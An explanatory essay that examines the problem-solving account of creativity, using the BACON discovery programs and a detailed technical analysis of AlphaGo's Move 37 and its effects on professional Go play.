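# Is creativity a kind of search? The problem-solving account of human creativity and what AlphaGo's Move 37 shows about it

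## What does it mean to say that creativity is search?

Creativity is the ability to produce things that are both new and valuable, such as a theorem, a tune or a recipe. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how people do this. One long-standing answer, the problem-solving account, is that creative thinking uses the same mental operations as ordinary problem solving, and that problem solving consists of searching through possibilities for one that meets a goal. On this view, a composer looking for a way back to the home key is doing the same kind of thing as a driver looking for a way round a closed road, though the composer's problem is vaguer and probably harder.

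Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the account in the 1950s, Newell and Shaw at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. They were pioneers of artificial intelligence who tested their ideas about thinking by writing computer programs. People who defend the account today often cite two examples. One is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in a game of Go in March 2016, astonishing expert players. The other is writing under strict rules, where a poet has to find words that fit metre, rhyme and sense together. Whether either example supports the account depends on what "search" and "creative" mean, and both words have fairly exact meanings in this literature.

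### Problem spaces and search

A problem space consists of a starting state, the moves that turn one state into another, and all the states that those moves can reach. The solver uses a goal test to decide when to stop. *Human Problem Solving* (Young, 2022) explains the idea with Rubik's Cube. The states are the more than 43 quintillion arrangements of the coloured squares, and the moves are the turns of the cube. The space is this large even though the player has only a few moves to choose from at any moment.

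A smaller puzzle is easier to follow all the way through. The task is to write the digits 1 to 9 in a three-by-three grid, using each digit once, so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. The start state is the empty grid, a move writes an unused digit in an empty square, and the goal test checks whether all eight sums are 15.

A solver could use exhaustive search, filling the grid in every possible way and checking each result. There are 362,880 ways to fill the grid, and eight of them work, all rotations or mirror images of one another. Someone who tried the grids in random order would check about 40,000, on average, before finding one that works.

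Most people would do better than that by using a heuristic, a rule or learned tendency that directs search to promising places but doesn't guarantee success. A solver might guess that the middle digit belongs in the middle square, because that square lies on four of the eight lines and an extreme digit there would throw off the sums of all four. Placing the middle digit there leaves 40,320 ways to fill the other squares, including all eight solutions.

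The puzzle is also a case of constraint satisfaction, which means finding something that meets several requirements at once. A solver can use the requirements to rule out options before trying them. With 5 in the middle, any two squares that face each other across it must add up to 10. Once the solver has chosen digits for the top left corner and a square beside it, the required sums determine the rest. There are only 48 such beginnings, and eight of them lead to a solution. (The guess that 5 goes in the middle can be proved. The four lines through the middle add up to 60, and they count every square once and the middle square three extra times. The nine digits total 45, so three times the middle digit is 15, and the middle digit is 5.) Constraint satisfaction is therefore compatible with search. It describes a kind of goal, and the solver can use the constraints to guide much of the search.

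"Search" in this sense covers much of what other people would call judgement. In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) described a problem solver as generating possible solutions one after another until one passes the test. Because time and memory are limited, they said, intelligence lies in "making wise choices of what to do next", so that good candidates turn up early. How the solver describes the problem also matters. Young points out that a Sudoku player who thinks of the puzzle as a set of completed grids, most of them wrong, searches a different space from a player who conceives of it another way. This description, usually called a representation, determines which moves the solver can consider.

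The Logic Theorist, one of the first programs of this kind, showed how much time a good heuristic can save. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) described it in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*. The program looked for proofs in symbolic logic. They gave it the axioms of Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and then 52 of the book's theorems in their printed order. It proved 38 of them, about half in less than a minute each. The main exhaustive method they could devise as an alternative would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes.

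### What counts as creative

We call people, processes and products creative, and a product can be an idea or an object. Most definitions begin with the product. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Creativity* (2023), psychologists widely agree that a creative product is new and valuable, and they call this the standard definition. Novelty alone is not enough, since a random string of letters can be new and, as Kant remarked, nonsense can be original.

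A creative idea need not be new to the world. Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz developed it first, because Newton did not copy it. The philosopher Margaret Boden therefore separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in all of history. She regards the first kind as the one psychologists have to explain. The distinction matters for programs that rediscover famous laws.

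Whether a creative thing must be valuable is more contentious. The philosophers Alison Hills and Alexander Bird argue that an elaborate torture device may be creative even if it kills its victims at once and so fails as a torture device. Berys Gaut defends a weaker requirement, that a creative thing be good of its kind, whether or not it is a good thing to have. A weak requirement like this is enough for the problem-solving account, because a search needs some test of success but its goal need not be worthwhile.

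Boden adds surprise to newness and value as a criterion for creativity. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?*, an essay for the National Humanities Center, she traces different sorts of surprise to different ways of having an idea. One of these, combinational creativity, joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when Niels Bohr compared the atom to the solar system. She notes that a computer can pair ideas endlessly, but the difficulty is finding pairs that have some point.

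Her other two kinds depend on what she calls a conceptual space, which is an established way of thinking and the ideas it allows. A style of painting, a theory in chemistry and a game's strategy are examples. Exploratory creativity finds new and valuable ideas inside such a space. Boden's example is Dickens, who put seven adjectives in front of a noun to describe Scrooge as "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner". English grammar had always permitted this. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Arnold Schoenberg gave up the requirement that a composition return at its close to the key it started in, which led him to atonal music, which the old rule had forbidden.

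A conceptual space looks a lot like a problem space, and exploratory creativity looks like search almost by definition. Transformational creativity, which changes the rules of the space, is harder to describe as search. In a comment on Boden's essay, the computer scientist Alan Bundy suggested that someone who changes the rules is exploring a higher space of possible sets of rules. He conceded that when a computer does this, a human programmer has nearly always done the difficult part by building the higher space beforehand.

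### The thesis and its sources

Newell, Shaw and Simon applied their theory to creativity in *The Processes of Creative Thinking* (1959), a RAND paper first written in 1958. They called problem solving creative when the problem is relatively new and difficult. Liu (1996), a design researcher, lists their conditions: the product has novelty and value for the thinker or the culture; the thinking is unconventional; it takes high motivation and persistence; and the problem is ill-defined at first, so formulating it is part of the work.

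No item in this list names a special mental operation. Persistence is how long someone keeps at a problem, vagueness belongs to the problem itself, and novelty and value belong to the result. A quarter of a century later, Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983) expressed the hypothesis in similar terms in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*. They proposed that creative thinking is distinguished by the poor structure of its problems and the stubbornness of the people who attack them, while the underlying processes are ordinary. Unconventionality fits this account least well. If unconventional thinking means giving up ideas that everyone has accepted, it comes close to what Boden calls transformation, and it is not obvious that ordinary search includes it.

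Ill-defined problems are difficult for the search account because they lack nearly everything that makes up a problem space. Liu, drawing on Simon's papers of the 1970s, says that such a problem has no definite criterion for testing a proposed solution, no clear boundary around the relevant information and no fixed set of legal moves. The remedy is to break the problem into smaller, well-defined ones and solve those. Engineers and novelists both follow this sound advice, but there is no definite space to search until somebody finds the right pieces.

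Almost thirty years after the RAND paper, Simon's *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987) stated the thesis in its boldest form. If scientists are problem solvers, he argued, we don't need a separate theory of scientific discovery. Scientists formulate problems, find laws in data, design experiments and invent instruments, and they appear to do all this with the same general processes that a chess player uses to choose a move or a physician uses to make a diagnosis. In Simon's account, they mostly carry out heuristic search, in several problem spaces at once. He treated "insight" as recognition, in which a trained person sees a familiar pattern and remembers what goes with it. He thought words such as "creativity" and "genius" could be either dropped or defined in equally ordinary terms.

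Simon supported this with episodes from his own career, one of which shows both what the account can explain and what it can't. He wanted to explain why, of all the different words in a book, about half occur exactly once, a sixth exactly twice and a twelfth three times. He first looked for a formula, and found that 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)) yields 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 for *n* = 1, 2 and 3. These ratios of whole numbers made him think of factorials. He vaguely remembered having seen ratios of factorials in a table of integrals, searched his copy, and found the function he needed. Up to this point, the episode roughly fits his account of creativity as search guided by recognition.

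Next he had to explain why books should obey the formula. At some point he pictured a cascade of pools, each staying level because water flowed in from the pool above as fast as it flowed out to the pool below. The pools stood for words that had occurred once, twice, three times and so on, and a word moved to the next pool whenever the writer used it again. Working backwards from the known distribution, he could then show that a word's chance of being the next one written must be proportional to the number of times it has already occurred.

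Simon saw "no magic and no mystery" in this history, but he admitted that he had not accounted for the cascade at all and that his hands were "waving wildly". That is a larger concession than his tone suggests, because most readers would pick out the cascade as the creative step. The evidence is also weak because it comes from the theory's own inventor recalling work that was more than thirty years old. Simon thought old cases had one advantage, since a scientist working before the theory existed could not have been imitating it, but he did not claim to remember them well.

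### How BACON found Kepler's third law

Computer programs offered firmer evidence than memoirs. The best known is BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley began in the 1970s and developed with Simon and Gary Bradshaw. It searched tables of measurements for laws, and one of its test cases was Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the time it takes to orbit.

*Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) describes the three heuristics at the core of BACON. If two quantities rise together, BACON takes their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it takes their product. If a quantity stays nearly constant, it proposes that the quantity always has that value. BACON treats each ratio or product as a new column of measurements and applies the same rules to it.

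Miller and Banerjee (2025) rebuilt the BACON program in a modern computer language. In *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, they show the steps using three invented planets that obey the law exactly.

| Planet | Distance *D* | Period *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

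Distance and period rise together, so BACON takes the ratio *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets *D*²/*P*. The new quantity rises while *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies those two and gets *D*³/*P*², which is constant. The program stops and proposes that *D*³/*P*² has the same value for every planet. This is equivalent to Kepler's law that the period varies as the 3/2 power of the distance. With real measurements no quantity would be exactly constant, so the rebuilt version accepts a quantity as constant when all its values lie within a set fraction of their average.

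This is a small example of heuristic search. The states are algebraic combinations of *D* and *P*, the moves are multiplication and division, and the goal test is whether a combination is constant. At each step the program uses the last trend to choose its next move, without trying the others.

BACON also went beyond relations between two columns by rediscovering a law that the chemist Joseph Black worked out in about 1760. The law gives the temperature that results from mixing two substances, such as hot water and cold mercury. That temperature depends on each substance's specific heat, a property that earlier investigators had overlooked. When BACON found that its equations changed with the substance, it assigned each substance a number, and those numbers were the specific heats. The search therefore produced a new concept along with the law. It could do this because BACON's programmers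 had included a rule for attaching numbers to named things, but they had not programmed in anything about heat.

These programs started from essentially the same initial conditions as the human discoverers and made the same discoveries. Simon concluded that the programs contained processes "sufficient" for those discoveries, and so provided "a possible explanation" of the scientists' success.

The phrase about the same initial conditions matters a great deal, because someone has already decided to compare distance and period before BACON starts. Langley and Zytkow acknowledge that users give the program its variables and the values to try, and that it does not adapt its experiments to what it has observed. This leaves it little to search. In Miller and Banerjee's reconstruction, which caps the number of steps the program may take, the lowest cap that lets it reach Kepler's law leaves just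 ten possible relations to consider. Simon knew the problem, and compared finding suitable data to catching the rabbit, the first step in an old recipe for rabbit stew.

The heuristics also assume that laws take a particular form. Miller and Banerjee compared their version of BACON with PySR, a current program for finding equations. On a small, noisy set of 27 measurements, BACON recovered the form of Ohm's law for electric circuits and PySR did not. PySR was much more successful on larger and noisier data. BACON does well when the law is a simple product or ratio, as many laws in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century physics were.

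### Three claims to keep apart

People who say that creativity is search may mean any of three things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The sufficiency claim is that search can produce new, surprising and valuable results. The claim is not about human psychology, so the right evidence for it is a working system. BACON supports it only in part. The laws it found were valuable, but scientists had known them for generations, so they were new only to the program. Better evidence would be a result that experts did not already have, from a system whose designers had not built the answer into the set-up.

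The process claim is that people in fact create by searching. A program's success at the same task is some evidence for this claim but does not establish it. Newell and colleagues answered the objection that "similarity of function does not imply similarity of process" by arguing that a mechanism which demonstrably does the job is strong evidence for a theory, especially when rival theories cannot show that their mechanisms would work at all. This was a fair reply in 1958, when no other program could do what the Logic Theorist did. It is no longer convincing when two different mechanisms lead to the same result, and Bradshaw and colleagues themselves describe such a case. BACON reached Black's law from the data alone. A solver who assumed from the start that heat is conserved could derive the law with almost no search, and Black's own writings suggest that ideas of this kind helped him. The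 historical record does not settle how much each route contributed to his discovery.

Newell and colleagues also pointed to similarities in behaviour. The Logic Theorist failed to prove one theorem after they had removed the earlier results from its memory, then proved it in fifteen minutes when they put a single one back as a hint. People benefit from hints too, but so would almost any system that builds on stored results. Records of people working on problems are a better test of whether they use the same processes as the programs. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports an experiment in which fourteen people received Kepler's data without being told what the numbers measured. Four found the law and a fifth came very close, and what they said while working revealed heuristics similar to BACON's. This supports the process claim, but within limits, because the participants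 were given two columns of figures and asked to find the connection, while Kepler had to get that far by himself.

The reduction claim is that creativity is search and nothing else. Simon came close to making this claim in 1987, when he called the word "creativity" dispensable. No number of successful programs could establish it, and neither could a proof that people search whenever they create, because search might be only one of several ingredients. A creative achievement that depends on something besides search would count against the claim. Critics have proposed that this additional ingredient is a new way of framing the problem, the choice of a problem worth solving, or an agent who means what is made.

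A defender can answer each proposal by positing one more space to search. Simon did this with spaces of problems and of representations, and Bundy did it with a space of possible rules. The answer may well be right in a given case, but if a further space can always be posited, no achievement could count against the reduction claim, and we learn nothing about creativity from it. The claim has content where its defender can say what the states are, which moves connect them and what test ends the search. Simon and his colleagues could specify all of this for Kepler's law, but Simon could not do so for the cascade of pools.

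## How did AlphaGo find Move 37?

Move 37 is the best-known case of a search finding something experts did not already have. DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014, developed AlphaGo to play Go, an ancient Chinese board game for which programmers had long failed to write a strong program. In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, and won four of them. Move 37 was its 19th stone in the second game, and professional players at first took it for a mistake.

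### Why the move looked wrong

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but a player can capture a group of the opponent's connected stones and remove it from the board by filling every empty point next to it. Each player tries to surround more of the board than the other.

Players need few stones to enclose points near the edge of the board, because the edge forms part of the boundary. They call the enclosed area territory. A stone farther in may enclose nothing at first, but it helps its owner in later fights across the centre, an advantage called influence. The philosopher Marta Halina (2021) quotes a common proverb in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, "high move for influence, low move for territory", in which "high" means the fourth line from the edge and "low" the third. Much of the opening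 consists of fair trades between territory and influence.

A shoulder hit is one such trade. A player puts a stone diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side away from the edge, to press it toward the edge. The opponent usually gets safe territory along the edge, and the attacker gets influence over the centre. When the opposing stone is on the third line, the shoulder hit goes on the fourth, and the opponent can enclose a strip two points deep. A shoulder hit on the fifth line, against a stone on the fourth, lets the opponent enclose a strip three points deep. Players learned as children that a strip that deep was too much to give away.

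AlphaGo was playing black, and Lee had just extended down the right side with a stone on the fourth line. AlphaGo played Move 37 diagonally below that stone, on the fifth line. There were 36 stones on the board, the centre was almost empty, and no stones were under attack that might have forced such a move.

### The second game

Michael Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank who was commentating in English, put the stone on his display board and then moved it, apparently assuming that someone had relayed the wrong position. He later called the move creative and unique. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints an interview with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project and was in Seoul for the match. Silver remembered players thinking that the operator had made an error.

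The move also surprised DeepMind's own staff. Marc Lanctot, who had worked on AlphaGo, told Dharna and colleagues that Lucas Baker was explaining the games to others in the London office when AlphaGo played the move. Baker paused, then said he wouldn't expect to see it in a human game. The people in the room spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be.

Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply, according to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026), a short account by Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University. He pushed up alongside the black stone, AlphaGo extended towards the centre, Lee moved ahead of it, and AlphaGo then played elsewhere on the board.

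Accounts of the rest of the game differ. Lee said he had never felt ahead and that AlphaGo had played a nearly perfect game. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the program had been confident from about the halfway point, when professional commentators still couldn't tell who was winning. The Korean professional An Younggil thought the lead had changed hands several times before the endgame. He found Move 37 intriguing, but called Lee's answer exquisite and reserved "brilliant" for three much later moves, 151, 157 and 159. Lee resigned after 211 moves.

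### What the program had learned beforehand

Nobody can search Go exhaustively. A game lasts about 150 moves with about 250 choices at each, and Dean puts the number of possible lines of play at roughly 10^360. AlphaGo therefore needs one heuristic to pick the moves worth considering and another to judge a position without playing it to the end.

In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain how they obtained both by training neural networks. A neural network is a program with millions of adjustable numbers, and training tunes those numbers until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. The paper describes the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil in October 2015. The version that played Lee five months later was stronger, but most of what people outside DeepMind know about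 how it worked comes from this paper.

AlphaGo's developers first trained a policy network, which takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. They used about 30 million positions from games between strong players on KGS, an online Go server, and adjusted the network each time to give the human's move a higher probability. In games it had not seen, the network predicted the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.

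A network trained this way imitates people, including their mistakes. Silver and colleagues therefore made a copy of the network and had it play more than a million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, they adjusted the copy to make the moves it had played more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

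The value network takes a position and estimates who will win. Silver and colleagues first trained one on complete human games, but it memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and all share one outcome. They then generated 30 million new games and took only one position from each. The imitation network played the opening of each game, the program made one random legal move, and the self-play network finished the game for both sides. They kept the position immediately after the random move.

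Silver and colleagues did this to make the data more varied, but it also matters for a move like the 37th. A network trained only on sensible human positions may evaluate strange ones poorly. This network was trained on millions of positions that followed moves players would be unlikely to choose, each labelled with the result of the game.

The last component is a much cruder policy that chooses a move in two millionths of a second, compared with three thousandths for the policy network. It predicts the human move only 24% of the time, but it is fast enough to play a game from any position to the end, and the result provides a second estimate of who is ahead.

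### How the search picks a move

AlphaGo combines these parts using Monte Carlo tree search, a method that simulates many possible continuations and runs more simulations of moves that do well. The method was already about ten years old. It deliberately leaves some moves out, and Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls how this upset researchers who had grown up with programs that tried every move, since a harmless-looking move may hide a deep attack.

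The program builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are possible moves. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each position until it comes to the end of the tree.
2. Expansion. If simulations have reached that point often enough, the program adds the new position to the tree. The policy network gives each legal move from there a probability, called its prior.
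3. Evaluation. The value network estimates who will win from the position, and the fast policy plays one game from it to the end. The program averages the two results.
4. Backup. The program carries the average back along the path and updates the record of every move on it.

The score in the first step decides where the search goes. For a move *a* in position *s* it is

*Q*(*s*,*a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*,*a*) · √Σ*N* / (1 + *N*(*s*,*a*))

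*Q* is the average result of all the simulations that have gone through the move. *P* is the move's prior, *N* is the number of times the search has visited it, and Σ*N* is the total visits to all moves from that position. The constant *c*, which Silver and colleagues set at 5, sets the weight of the second term.

The second term is a bonus that starts large for moves with a high prior, so the search tries them early. The bonus shrinks each time the search visits the move, and the average result gradually matters more. While a move remains unvisited, the top of the fraction keeps growing and the bottom stays at 1, so its bonus slowly rises.

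When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the best average result. An average over a few simulations can be high by luck, whereas the search gives many visits only to moves that keep doing well. Each result counts only as a win or a loss, regardless of the margin. A likely win by a point and a half therefore scores higher than a less likely win by twenty points, which is one reason some of AlphaGo's moves looked slack to professionals.

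Silver and colleagues measured how much each part of AlphaGo contributed by removing parts and having the resulting programs play one another, with five seconds a move. On their scale, a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games.

| Version of AlphaGo | Rating |
|---|---|
| Complete program on one machine | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
| Without fast simulated games | 2177 |
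| With simple patterns in place of the policy network | 2077 |
| Policy network alone, with no search | 1517 |

Removing the search weakens AlphaGo more than removing any other single part. But the search is strong because of what the networks have learned. With neither network, the same tree search rates only 1457, slightly below the policy network alone. In its match with Fan Hui, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than the chess program Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaGo is a clear case of heuristic search, and it relies mostly on its heuristics.

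### One in ten thousand

Almost every account of Move 37 gives it odds of 1 in 10,000, but the accounts differ on what those odds refer to. Shortly after the match, Google wrote that, according to its data, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human". A Google DeepMind page shortens this to the chance "of being used", which could easily mean the chance that AlphaGo would play it. Fan Hui, writing for Google Arts & Culture, attributes the number to AlphaGo's calculations but applies it to human players.

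Dean traces the figure to the imitation policy, the network trained on human games, which fits Google's original wording. The figure estimates how likely a strong human player was to choose the move. It can't be the chance that AlphaGo would play it, because AlphaGo plays the move its search visited most rather than drawing one at random from the policy network.

In the published design, the same network also supplies the prior probabilities for the search. Silver and colleagues tried using the stronger self-play network instead, and the program played worse. They suggest this is because people pick out a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrates on the single best one. If the Seoul version worked the same way, the search began by giving the move AlphaGo ended up playing a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

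There were 325 empty points on the board, so a player choosing among them at random would have picked this one about 30 times as often as the network predicted. The network had learned to rate the move as less likely than chance. But low probabilities are common. The network puts most of its probability on a few moves, and nearly all the others are improbable because they are bad. An estimate that small is also unlikely to be accurate, since few training games would contain anything comparable. Google gave the same odds for move 78 of the fourth game, the move with which Lee, a human, turned the game in his favor.

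### How a search can overrule its own heuristic

With a prior that low, the search might never have evaluated the move. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* raises this possibility and points out that nothing in the published paper guarantees that every legal move is evaluated even once. The selection rule reduces this risk because an untried move's bonus keeps rising as the search simulates other moves, so the search will eventually try it if it runs long enough.

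An invented example shows roughly how long the search can take to try a rare move. The favourite move has a prior of 0.4 and an average result that stays at 0.1, which is about a 55% chance of winning on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). The rare move has a prior of 0.0001, and an untried move's average result counts as 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, the favourite receives every simulation until the rare move's score passes it.

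| Simulations so far | Favourite's score | Rare move's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.298 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.163 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.120 | 0.050 |
| 40,000 | 0.110 | 0.100 |
| 48,000 | 0.109 | 0.110 |

After *n* simulations, the favourite's score is close to 0.1 + 2/√*n* and the rare move's score is 0.0005√*n*. The two scores are equal when √*n* is about 218, so the search first tries the rare move after a little under 48,000 simulations.

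If the first simulation returns an evaluation of 0.3, the rare move's score jumps to about 0.35 and it gets the next simulation too. It keeps getting simulations as long as its average stays well above the favourite's score. If the first simulation returns −0.1, the search does not try the move again until it has run roughly 656,000 simulations.

The program chooses the move with the most visits, so even a good rare move has to catch up. It would need about 48,000 more visits to overtake the favourite, making about 96,000 in all. Silver and colleagues designed the program to extend the search when the most visited move did not have the best average.

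The real program is more complicated. Other moves also take a share of the simulations, many simulations run at once, and AlphaGo rescales the policy network's probabilities before storing them, so odds of 1 in 10,000 would not enter the search as exactly 0.0001. But AlphaGo had ample time to run this many simulations. The fast policy could play about 1,000 games a second on each processor thread, and the largest version in the Fan Hui match used 1,202 processors. At a hundredth of that combined speed, 48,000 simulations would take about four seconds. AlphaGo spent more than a minute on each move in the first game against Lee, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*.

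So the published design could have found Move 37 this way, though nobody outside DeepMind can check that it did. For one position from an informal game against Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues published the policy network's probabilities, the values from both kinds of evaluation, and the share of simulations each move received. The same figures for Move 37 are not public. They would show how long the search took to reach the move, how it rated the alternatives, and whether the value network or the fast simulated games decided the choice.

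Much about the Seoul program is also known only in outline. DeepMind later disclosed that the program's networks were larger than those in the version that played Fan Hui, and that its value network had learned from games the whole program played against itself. DeepMind has not released the program or its trained networks, and reports of the hardware differ. Some say the program used about the same computing power as in the Fan Hui match, while *The Economist* reported that it used 1,920 processors, up from 1,202.

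### Was it the best move?

In a ten-year retrospective, Google DeepMind (2026) calls Move 37 decisive and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. Silver similarly remembers it as a move that made a beautiful pattern in the middle of the board and ended up winning.

Analysis by later Go programs suggests that Move 37 played a smaller role. KataGo, a free program much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, rates it a very good move, but its estimate of who will win hardly changes over Move 37 and the next two or three moves. Black had other moves that were about as good, and Lee's reply was sound. KataGo's ratings are estimates and cannot settle which of several nearly equal moves is best. But they are strong evidence against calling the move decisive, since a move that decides a game should shift the odds. The stone's later usefulness is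 weak evidence of foresight, because the game went on for another 174 moves and a stone near the centre was likely to become useful at some point.

KataGo also complicates the view that AlphaGo's search simply overruled its heuristic. Before any search, one of KataGo's recent networks gives the move a probability of about 25%. The move is therefore an obvious candidate for a network that learned mainly from self-play, even though a network trained on human games gave it very little probability. This is possible because the position has no capture to calculate and no forced sequence to follow. A strong player can see the likely continuations without much trouble. The hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will be worth having fifty or a hundred moves later, which neither a person nor a program can work out by following every line. In 2016 the search had to overcome a low prior probability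 to reach the move, but it kept exploring the move because of a learned judgement about the centre of the board.

### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017, DeepMind tested whether AlphaGo owed its success to the human games it started from. Its new program, AlphaGo Zero, was given the rules of Go but no human games, and began by playing at random. A single network replaced the policy network and the value network, and the program no longer played fast games to the end.

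AlphaGo Zero learned from its own searches. Before each move it ran a tree search, and training then adjusted the network's probabilities towards the share of visits that the search had given each move. If the search found that a move the network had rated unlikely was good, training raised that move's probability, and later searches started from the higher value. As the network improved, the search became stronger and produced better examples for the network to learn from. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games of a match against the version that had beaten Lee.

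In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Silver says that over 40 days of training the program rediscovered the *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that players had refined over centuries. He says it then replaced some of them with its own sequences, which professionals have since studied and now play in top-level competition.

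## Was Move 37 creative, and what does it prove?

The people closest to the match had few doubts that Move 37 was creative. Lee Sedol said in the documentary *AlphaGo* that he had thought of the program as a machine that calculates probabilities until this move changed his mind. He called the move "really creative and beautiful". Fan Hui assumed at first that AlphaGo had made a mistake, then called the move beautiful and said he had never seen a person play it. Demis Hassabis argued that a creative move has to be effective as well as original, since anyone can play an original move by putting a stone down at random, and he thought Move 37 was effective. David Silver, in MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), called it creative because it departed from the way people had learned to play over thousands of years.

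These reasons are close to Boden's three criteria of newness, surprise and value. Nobody disputes that the move was surprising, and it was also valuable, though it probably didn't decide the game. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, found that by the 21st move, 99% of professional games have reached a sequence that no earlier game in their records contains. Almost any 37th move is new in that sense. The idea behind AlphaGo's move was also new, because strong players had learned not to play a fifth-line shoulder hit in positions like this one.

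AlphaGo was estimating its chances of winning when it chose Move 37, though Lee's remark suggests that a machine calculating probabilities could not be creative. A defender of the problem-solving account can agree with Lee that the move was creative and deny that the calculation counted against its creativity.

Silver also calls the program's learning creative. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, he describes self-play as millions of "micro discoveries", in which the program tries something, finds that it works and builds on it. Speaking about AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, he told MIT Technology Review that learning from scratch is "almost the essence of creativity". Silver is not a neutral judge of his own programs, but he is right that nobody gave AlphaZero its strategies. Its discoveries were therefore independent,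 but not necessarily new to the world. AlphaGo Zero, for example, independently found the standard corner sequences centuries after people did.

### Exploration or transformation?

The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy counts Move 37 as exploration within fixed rules. In Boden's terms, this is exploratory creativity. If the rules of Go define the conceptual space, he is clearly right, because they had always allowed the move, just as English grammar had always allowed the seven adjectives Dickens used.

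Halina instead credits AlphaGo with transformational creativity. Go players' shared proverbs, standard sequences and idea of a fair trade form a conceptual space in Boden's sense, and AlphaGo's games upset all of them. Halina's evidence goes well beyond Move 37. AlphaGo regularly left corner sequences before professionals thought they were finished, and it would crawl repeatedly along the second line from the edge, known in a proverb as "the route to defeat". Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to a later version in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his conclusion that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

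Du Sautoy and Halina can both be right, because they are describing different spaces. The human players gave up a rule, but AlphaGo's own space, the set of legal positions, stayed the same throughout. The closest thing the program had to a convention was the low probability that its imitation network gave to Move 37. The search overrode that probability in one position without changing the network. Training later led AlphaGo Zero to drop standard sequences it had used earlier, but this changed only its heuristics, not its legal moves or its goal.

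Halina calls AlphaGo "responsible for" the transformation, which is fair as a claim about cause. But a fossil can overturn a theory of evolution without being creative, so the effect on players can't show that the program's own thinking was transformational. The size of that effect has to be measured from game records.

### What happened to human play

Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, they had KataGo choose its own move in the same position and compared the two moves' chances of winning. A human move as good as KataGo's scores 100, and one whose chance of winning is three percentage points lower scores 97. They also recorded the move at which each game's sequence first became new to their database, and they counted a game as more novel the earlier this happened.

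The quality of moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Games also began to depart from the historical record after fewer moves. To connect the two trends, Shin and colleagues compared the move that first made each game new with all the other moves, allowing for differences between players and between stages of the game. The table gives average quality in percentage points, relative to ordinary moves before superhuman programs appeared.

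| Type of move | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| The move that made the game new | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Moves that departed from precedent used to be about 0.6 points worse than ordinary moves, and afterwards they were only about 0.1 points worse. So professionals became much better at choosing new moves. This can't directly account for much of the overall improvement, because the study covers up to sixty moves a game and counts only one of them as new. Ordinary moves improved as well. The title's phrase "by increasing novelty" is a causal claim that Shin and colleagues leave to future research.

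They tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. The quality of human moves still rose when they left out the roughly 40% that matched KataGo's choice. It also rose for moves 21 to 50, when nearly every game already differs from all earlier ones, and for replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. Adding 600,000 computer moves to the record, as if they had been played before 2016, hardly changed the trend in novelty.

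In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale finds none of these tests convincing. The measure of novelty comes from chess, where players memorise whole positions. Go players memorise local sequences in the corners and along the sides, which barely affect one another early in the game. On move 7, one of the blogger's practice games reached a position that wasn't in a database of 80,000 games, yet by move 36 both players had still made only local moves they had memorised. A player can also memorise several of the ten or more opening moves that a program rates about equally. Memorisation could therefore improve results on all of the tests.

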